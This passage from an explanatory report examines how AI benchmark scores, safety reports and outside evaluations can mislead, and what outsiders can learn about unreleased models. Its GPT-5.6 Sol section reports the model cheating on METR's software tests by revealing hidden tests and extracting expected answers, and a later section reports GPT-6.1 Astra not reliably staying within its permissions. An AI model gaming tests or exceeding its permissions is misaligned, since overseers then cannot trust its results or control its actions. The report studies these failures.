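Keeping questions private makes contamination less likely. An informal comparison, from April 2026 or later, suggests that this affects how far open-weight models seem to lag behind closed ones, whose weights can't be downloaded. It used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between when the first closed model reached each threshold and when the first open-weight model did.

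Open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on the private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on the public ones. This may be because their developers trained more heavily on public tests or similar questions.

Other explanations are possible. The private benchmarks cover different skills, and include all three of the reasoning benchmarks, on which the gap was widest. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and technical faults there could lower the scores. Some private benchmarks are also only partly private. For example, OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have made closed models look further ahead.

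Even if contamination explains the whole difference, the comparison can't show how much contamination raises scores overall. If it helped open-weight and closed models equally, both would look better than they are, but the gap would stay about the same.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol's submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

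The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% if METR leaves them out and 70% if METR counts them as successes. The task is therefore too long for the model under the first rule and well within its ability under the third.

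Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be untrue, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. This conclusion fits the lowest figure best. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

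For a company that wants to delegate software work and have it done without cheating, 11.3 hours is the safest of the three figures. The cheating itself also matters to someone worried about hacking, because finding and exploiting faults in a test takes some of the same skills as attacking other software. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so another tester might get a different result with the same model.

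### Correcting for each error

A reader can allow for many of these errors if the report contains the right details. The table does not cover the exaggeration that comes from choosing the best of several versions or runs.

| Cause | Effect on the score | What the report must state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small computing budget | Too low | The limit, and whether the score was still rising when it ran out |
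| Weak harness | Too low | The tools, memory and instructions, and the score with at least one other harness |
| Refusals counted as failures | Too low | Which safeguards were on, and how many times the model refused |
| Tasks too easy for the model | Too low | How many tasks remained unsolved |
| Scoring that rejects correct answers | Too low | The estimated share of faulty tasks, and how reviewers chose the tasks they checked |
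| Many submissions, with feedback | Too high for users who get one attempt | The number of submissions, the feedback, and the score for the first answer |
| Contamination | Too high | When the tasks became public, and the score on new or private tasks |
| Cheating | Too high if it counts as success, possibly too low if it counts as failure | The number of attempts with cheating, and the score under each rule |
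| Model recognises the test | Either | Any signs of recognition, and whether results changed when the test looked more like real use |

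## What do safety reports and outside evaluations leave out?

Safety reports usually give a dangerous-capability score but leave out details a reader needs to check it, such as a sample question, the full elicitation method or the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Outside evaluators fill some of these gaps, but they often get only days with a model and depend on its developer for access.

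### What a reader needs to check a result

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 58% on a private biology test and concludes that the model couldn't help a novice make a weapon. To check that conclusion, a reader would need to know how experts did on the same test, how many questions it had and whether the model's safeguards were on.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what a system card should disclose about each benchmark of chemical or biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

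| Group | Criteria | What the system card should include, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of misuse the test is about, the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, how the authors checked the answers, and how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts and tools |
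| Model performance | 3 | The average score, the margin of error and the number of runs |
| Comparison | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any disagreement among reviewers |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. The information must be in the system card itself, because readers may never find a detail that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. STREAM grades how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. It also doesn't cover uplift studies, which need to report different details.

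Even the number of questions on a test can change what a result means. In one of their sample disclosures, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A model that would get 65% of such questions right in the long run would still score below 60% about a quarter of the time on a test with 33 questions, but only about 2.5% of the time on one with 330.

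### How three system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one card fully met eight and partly met another eight. Descriptions of individual tests were much less complete. Anthropic's best description at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google's best met 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

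None of the cards met the other seven criteria. Most notably, none gave a sample question, full elicitation details, or the specific evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Safety reports can hide a model's progress by leaving out context. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit evaluator SecureBio, asks models to solve problems with laboratory experiments. In the o3 system card, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published after the card. But someone who read only the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

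Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. That is more alarming than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini, although the virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test.

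The developers released all three cards before STREAM existed, and the three graders had helped write the standard. The graders chose these cards partly because they were unusually detailed, so most cards from that period would probably have scored worse. Cards for later models may score better, since Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Is transparency getting worse?

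A broader measure seems to show the opposite trend. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

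Much of that fall in the average score may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, which averaged 21.5 points. Without those companies, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about their practices fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

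The index is only a rough guide to how well a company reports dangerous capabilities, because just nine of its 100 indicators are in the groups on capabilities and risks. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, for a model that was never at the frontier. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluation results but often omit the detail needed to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

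### Standard forms for evaluation results

The Evaluation Cards database of Reuel and colleagues is meant to make gaps in reporting easier to see. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in the database, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second score to compare it with. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to reproduce it, and developers had supplied 0.0%. Some developers may have described their settings in documents that the database didn't capture.

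*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each model, based on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. The summary links each score to its benchmark, scoring rule and type of prompt, and has a section for outside risk assessments. The example card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has no results under safety evaluations or outside assessments. Readers are more likely to notice an empty section in a short summary than a missing paragraph in a 200-page system card.

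Reporting forms can show that something is missing, but they rarely show why, and developers often don't explain the omission. A reason that justifies withholding one detail may not justify withholding another.

### Commercial secrecy

In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also keep elicitation details private because those details are commercially valuable.

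The strongest defence of this secrecy is that having to publish every prompt and tool would give a developer less reason to test its next model as thoroughly. A developer may spend months learning how to get the best performance from its model, and publication would give competitors that work for free.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tension in outside testing, where evaluators need enough access to test a system that its developer wants to keep private. Evaluators also need to keep their questions private, because a developer that saw them could train its next model on them.

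This defence works well for a harness or a training method, but not for the number of questions, the margin of error or the scores of human experts, which would help a competitor very little. For a published benchmark, the developer could simply copy some of these details from the original paper.

### Hazardous detail

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, including specific steps in making them, but gives no example questions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall textbook facts or plan a difficult procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out examples for security reasons or to avoid contamination.

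Developers have strong reasons to be cautious about what they publish. A developer can't take back a dangerous detail once it is public, and it doesn't know what an attacker already has. A question might seem harmless but supply the one step that someone was missing. Even without technical content, a list of the questions a model answers well would show an attacker where to use it.

Developers can often redact the dangerous details of a test question and publish the rest, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps. A reader can still see that the question asks for a detailed protocol, that the redacted steps take up about 600 words, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test.

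If even a redacted example would be too risky to publish, STREAM lets the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The developer doesn't lose marks for withholding the details from the public.

### Results that developers publish late or not at all

In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

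OpenAI said GPT-4.1 had no safety report because it wasn't a frontier model. This is reasonable if the developer has already published a full report on a stronger model, because safety staff who write a long report on every minor release have less time to test the major ones. Early results can also contain mistakes that a few more weeks of checking would catch. Some people argue that the White House promise didn't require a report on the day of release.

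These arguments are much weaker for a new flagship model. On release day, Google could have published a single page listing the tests it had run, the ones it had not finished and the date of the full report. This would have taken little time, and readers would have known whether to expect bad news later.

Unpublished results are also the hardest omission to detect. McCaslin and colleagues say the drug company Merck, for example, hid worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Neither of the AI cases is evidence that worrying results were hidden, but if they had been, an outsider could not have told from what was published.

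### Terms of access

Outside evaluators could publish what developers don't, but developers set many of the conditions for outside testing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get access to other versions. Such tests can miss abilities that anyone who got around the safeguards could use.

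Published findings can also leave out details. The same paper notes that AISI published anonymised results for four leading models in 2024. Readers learned something about frontier models, but they couldn't compare a result with the developer's own claims because they didn't know whose model it was.

Developers can reply that restrictions make early testing possible. An unreleased model is very valuable, and each person with access adds to the risk of a leak. If evaluators could publish anything at any time, developers might give them nothing until after release, too late to fix a problem before the public could use the model. Anonymity may also persuade a company to take part in a comparison it expects to lose.

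Developers support outside testing in principle. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the role of such testing "critical", and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends it "where appropriate". But as long as access is voluntary, each company decides for itself when outside testing is appropriate.

### How independent are outside evaluators?

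NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment, but then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators work in, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

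Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, gives a similar account. Some testers said they now got days to test a model instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they couldn't run large tests in the time available.

Short tests tend to make models look safer than they are. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a particular serious flaw on each day of testing. Its chance of finding the flaw is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, within four days and about 88% within 20. A clean result after four days is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than one after 20, although a problem that SecureBio found in four days would be just as real.

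Evaluators also have reasons to avoid offending developers. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

METR has disclosed several ties to AI developers. It says access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR also says it takes no other payment from AI companies and chooses its own research methods.

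In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This could solve the problem of short testing windows. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

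A finding can be true even if the evaluator has a conflict of interest. METR still published its findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, though they must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. The greater risk is probably that a conflict influences decisions readers can't see, such as which tests an evaluator proposes, how it words a criticism or whether it objects when a developer shortens the schedule. Evaluators that disclose their ties can therefore look worse than those that don't, even though they give readers more information.

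Complete independence may also be unrealistic. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. University researchers can avoid some of these ties by testing released models, but they then can't find problems before release.

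Outsiders also do little checking of how companies use test results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but finds that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, numerical thresholds or clear rules about who decides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

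### What outsiders can check without the details

When a developer withholds details, outsiders can still ask whether someone else has seen them. A reviewer's signed statement, or *attestation*, is useful when it names the reviewer and specifies what they examined. Readers can check almost nothing in the statement "Independent experts reviewed our biology tests." A much better statement would name an institute and state that its staff read all 33 questions, compared them with the public description and confirmed that the testers used a version of the model without refusal training. Readers also need to know who paid the reviewer and whether the reviewer was free to publish an objection.

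An attestation covers only what the reviewer saw. Someone who has read the questions can confirm that they are difficult, but can't confirm the model's score without seeing its answers. If several reviewers saw the same selected documents, their attestations share any bias in the selection.

Developers can make their conclusions easier to check by registering their thresholds before testing. Suppose a developer plans to treat a score below 60% as evidence that its model is safe, and the model scores 63%. If nobody else knew about the threshold, the developer could decide that the test was too easy and raise the threshold to 70%. That decision might be right, but readers wouldn't know that the model had exceeded the original threshold. If the developer had registered the threshold with a named outside body, it would have to explain the change.

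The developer can commit to a threshold before the test without revealing it, by publishing a hash of the document that contains the threshold. When the developer releases the document with the results, anyone can check that the text hasn't changed. The same method would work for a private set of questions that the developer plans to release years later. A hash can't show that a threshold was sensible, or that the developer didn't register several and reveal only the most convenient one, so readers should also look for a complete list of registered tests.

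Current practice falls short of this. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks. But a developer usually bases its conclusion on several tests, and neither company's card explained which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Because the tests are still immature, developers may reasonably want to use their judgement. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could register an indicative set of results without promising to follow it.

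### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, written by Stephen Casper and three colleagues and published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

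Of the findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

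The 86% is the share of serious problems with no documented response, so it could include problems that companies addressed. A company may have fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator, included the fix in its next model, or kept quiet to avoid alerting attackers to the weakness. If companies had quietly dealt with half of these 154 findings, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%. The public record alone is compatible with any response rate from 14% to 100%.

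The sample may also leave out some of the cases where outside testing worked best. An evaluator that finds a flaw before release can report it privately, and if the developer fixes it in time, neither may publish anything. A documented response also doesn't prove that the fix worked, because attackers might get around a new filter a week after the company announces it.

A hospital that reads about a serious flaw in a model usually can't tell from the company's publications whether the flaw is still there. Dhar and colleagues propose that each evaluation report link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team responsible for replying, and that the developer publish deadlines for its decisions. A public reply such as "we couldn't reproduce this" or "we fixed this in the June version" would take a few lines and could usually leave out the technical details.

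Until companies do this, outsiders can repeat the original tests. If the same version of the model still has the flaw, the company has not fixed it in that version, even if it has worked on a fix privately. If the flaw is gone, users are safer from that attack, but the company may have fixed it for reasons unrelated to the report.

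## What can outsiders learn about unreleased models?

Outsiders can't test unreleased models themselves, so they have to rely on how long companies took to release earlier models and on indirect evidence such as leaks, data-centre construction and work that a model has produced. The best undisclosed models are probably a few weeks to a few months ahead of the public frontier. Outsiders can allow for a gap that small in their estimates, unless it grows without their noticing.

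### Why companies hold models back

A newly trained model isn't ready to sell. According to *Under the Radar*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, the developer's staff spend weeks teaching it to refuse harmful requests, making it cheaper to run and improving it on important tasks. They also test it for dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, other employees can use the model for their own work.

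Some models never reach the public because their developers consider them too dangerous. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 but didn't plan a general release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company feared that the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws would help people attack major operating systems and browsers.

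Companies also have commercial reasons not to release a model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a company whose model speeds up AI research may not want to sell the same help to its competitors. Competitors could also train their own models on the model's answers, which is called *distillation*. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper ones distilled from them.

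Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, ten predicted that companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and four predicted a public release.

But competition discourages companies from holding models back, because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers and a rival may overtake it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for much more than three months.

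### How long do models stay inside?

| Model | First known date | When outsiders learned of it or got it | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | End of the main phase of training, 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Early version in existence, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers get access, July 2025 | Release, August 2025 | 3 weeks |
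| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Unknown |

Averaging these intervals would be a mistake because they begin and end with different events. OpenAI had probably used GPT-5 internally before it gave outside testers access, so three weeks is a minimum. The public knew about o3 throughout its four-month interval, and the version OpenAI released differed from the one the ARC Prize Foundation had tested in December. The table also includes only models that somebody eventually disclosed.

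Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra mainly from a news report. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI had shelved the model's release after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement was already present in GPT-6.1 Astra.

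An unreleased model isn't necessarily better than everything on the market, and it advances the true frontier only if its developer is already near it. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores on Artificial Analysis's index of about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored between the other two Astra models, it would have scored below Claude Fable 5.2, a competitor's model.

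### Are undisclosed models two months ahead?

According to the America First Policy Institute, the leading companies' undisclosed models were roughly two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. The text of its article doesn't name anyone who measured this, describe a method or give a margin of error. The figure might come from benchmark scores, release dates or conversations with staff. The institute also had a reason to emphasise the gap, since it wanted the government to have access to undisclosed models. Until someone traces the figure to its source, it should be rated 3, "possibly true", on the Admiralty scale.

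Another estimate gives a similar figure but doesn't measure the same thing. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He says the company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. His estimate covers everything an employee might learn that helps with AI safety, including how companies train models to behave well and how trustworthy their managers are. He doubts that employees now learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders do.

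The case of o3 allows a rough independent check. Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI score of 147.1. When OpenAI announced o3 in December, the best public model was its own o1, with 142.7. By the time OpenAI released o3 in April, the best was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.6. If the December version of o3 was about as capable as the released one, its lead over public models shrank from 4.4 points to about 2.5 before its release. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, its lead went from almost four months of progress to about two.

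This is roughly consistent with the institute's figure, but it covers only one model, from a year earlier. OpenAI may also have had a better model than o3 by April 2025, in which case its best internal model had a larger lead.

The gap also depends on where the outsider is. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 model releases, examines cases in which leading companies released models late in those markets or not at all. The gap can also widen without any progress inside the companies, if a public model is withdrawn. This may have happened after the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5, the public version, on 30 June.

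### From months to missing capability

At 14 ECI points a year, a two-month lag corresponds to about 2.3 points (14 × 2/12). That is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, since Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o3 is 3.2 points wide. A six-month lag would correspond to 7 points.

If publicly known models trail undisclosed ones by a constant interval, outsiders can easily correct for the lag, and they see the same rate of progress as insiders. For example, if undisclosed models are always two months ahead and the best publicly known model reaches a worrying score in June, some company reached that score in April. Someone preparing hospital networks for the first model at that level could move every forecast two months earlier.

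The correction fails if the lag grows. Suppose undisclosed models start 2.3 points ahead and improve by 28 points a year because they help build their successors, while public models still improve by 14. After six months, the undisclosed models would be 9.3 points ahead, which is eight months of progress at the public rate. After a year, they would be 16.3 points ahead, or 14 months. Public scores would keep rising at the same rate, so nobody could detect the growing gap from them.

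An unknown lag is also a problem, even if it is constant. If the lag could be anything from three weeks to six months, undisclosed models could be between 0.8 and 7 points ahead of the public frontier. Adding 2.3 points to the public frontier might overstate the best model's score by up to 1.5 points or understate it by up to 4.7.

Even a lag of known length may be hard to convert into points, because progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. At that rate, a two-month lag would equal 4 points instead of 2.3.

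Mythos Preview is a more extreme example. Anthropic's chart, which uses a version of the index that isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, seems to put the model at about 161 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for less than three weeks when Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally. For the next six weeks, the company had a model about 8 points better than the one it was selling, a gain that would normally take seven months. A reader who knew only that the model stayed secret for six weeks would have expected a lead of 1.6 points. A competitor's public model may have been closer to Mythos Preview than Opus 4.6 was.

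Disagreement over whether the gap between unreleased and public models will grow or shrink is mostly about competition. Buck thinks competitive pressure will shorten release delays in the near term, but a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up research. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is already widening, because companies now give some models to selected cyber defenders before the public. The short leads since GPT-4 support Buck's near-term view, but they are based on released models' scores, so they can't rule out a growing lead inside one company.

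Companies could settle much of this argument by publishing scores for their internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing so after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It also suggests that companies disclose how internal models differ from public ones and what share of internal computing the internal models use. At the usual rate of progress, scores that are 90 days old would be about 3.5 points out of date. Disclosure might alert competitors to a new model early, so the paper suggests sharing the most sensitive details only with auditors and regulators.

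### Leaks, staff statements and other traces

Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can all report what they find in released models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that internal use generates no such signals, so outsiders learn only what companies choose to disclose. This is mostly true of capabilities, though companies sometimes reveal things by accident.

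On 26 March 2026, 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of the announcement. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The leak was good evidence that the model existed and that Anthropic was worried about it, but weaker evidence that the model was far ahead, because the draft was a company's description of its own product.

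Some leaks reveal even less. AI Frontiers describes how a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models in July 2025. Many of these may have been old versions, small variants or failed experiments, so nobody could judge how far ahead xAI was without testing the best of them.

Staff statements are more useful when they are specific. "Our next model will amaze people" could describe almost any model. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average, and outsiders can at least ask whether that figure came from measuring finished work or from asking people how much faster they felt. Rumours also suffer from selection bias. Buck writes that the researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while others occasionally let secrets slip.

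Job adverts are even weaker evidence. A company that advertises for ten biosecurity specialists may have found a dangerous capability, or it may just want to be ready for one. As with Flyorov's missing papers, the strength of the evidence depends on how often each explanation would produce it.

Outsiders can also learn about a restricted model from the work of the people who have access to it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that partners were already using Mythos Preview to find and fix serious software flaws. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 such flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing fits, and the increase is too large to be ordinary variation. But some organisations may have used other models or put more people on the work, and others may have held back older discoveries until a fix was ready. The count is therefore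 better evidence that AI was changing security work than that Mythos Preview had a particular level of skill.

### Estimating training compute from data centres

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a large data centre holds by dividing its power use by the power each chip needs. Satellite images show the site's buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and permits or power contracts may give its planned power use. If a site uses 150 megawatts and each chip accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site has about 100,000 chips.

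The next step is to estimate how many calculations a training run on those chips could involve:

training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Suppose each of 100,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, utilisation is 40%, and training lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Then the total is 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

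Small errors in each input multiply. With 80,000 chips, 30% utilisation and 60 days, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. With 120,000 chips, 50% utilisation and 120 days, it would be 6.2 × 10²⁶, five times as much. All of these inputs are plausible for the same buildings.

The number of chips can also change during the run. Epoch AI believes developers can add newly bought chips partway through with some engineering effort. If the site in the example doubled to 200,000 chips after 45 days, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²⁶, and an analyst who had only an early satellite image would miss a third of it.

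The most serious problem is that nobody can see from above what the chips are being used for. They may be training one large model, running hundreds of small experiments or running models for customers. Similarly, a supplier's accounts and its customers' spending plans can show roughly how much hardware a company has bought, but not how much of it was used for a particular model.

Even a perfect estimate of training compute would be a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is newer and more capable. OpenAI seems to have gained more from further training a smaller model, including training it to reason, than from making the original model bigger.

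Compute estimates are more useful for setting limits. If a site's chips could do only a third of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, an analyst can rule out a training run of that size there in that time. Construction and power connections also give some warning of when a much larger run will become possible, but they don't show whether the company will use the site that way or how good the model will be.

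### Work published from unreleased models

A company can show what an unreleased model can do without giving anyone access to it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI would not release this model for months, even though it launched GPT-5 in early August. GPT-5 was therefore not OpenAI's best model at mathematics when it launched.

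OpenAI gave outsiders much more to check in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can check those manuscripts without trusting OpenAI or using the model. They still have to confirm that the Lean version states the same theorem as the manuscript, since a Lean proof can be valid but establish a slightly different and much easier claim. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

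If the proofs are correct and new, they show that the model can do at least this much with the help it had. To work out how reliable it is, outsiders would also need to know how many problems it was given. If OpenAI gave the model 1,000 problems, 722 successes would be a rate of 72%. If it gave the model 100,000 and published only the successes, the rate would be 0.7%. Either result could be valuable to a mathematician, but a company planning to depend on the model would need to know the rate. Outsiders would also want to know how much computing power each proof took, who chose the problems and whether people corrected the model along the way.

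The manuscripts also don't show how far the model is ahead of public ones. Researchers could test this by giving public models the same problems, budget and tools. Those models would have to be trained before the manuscripts came out, because later ones may have seen the proofs. If a public model also solved most of the problems, the manuscripts would be evidence of OpenAI's effort more than of a large hidden lead. A wide difference in success rates would be better evidence of such a lead, though only in mathematics.

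Companies choose which outputs to publish, and are more likely to publish an impressive proof than a working cyber attack. An unreleased model's mathematical ability may therefore be easier to see than the abilities that security officials worry about most.

### Testing open-weight models directly

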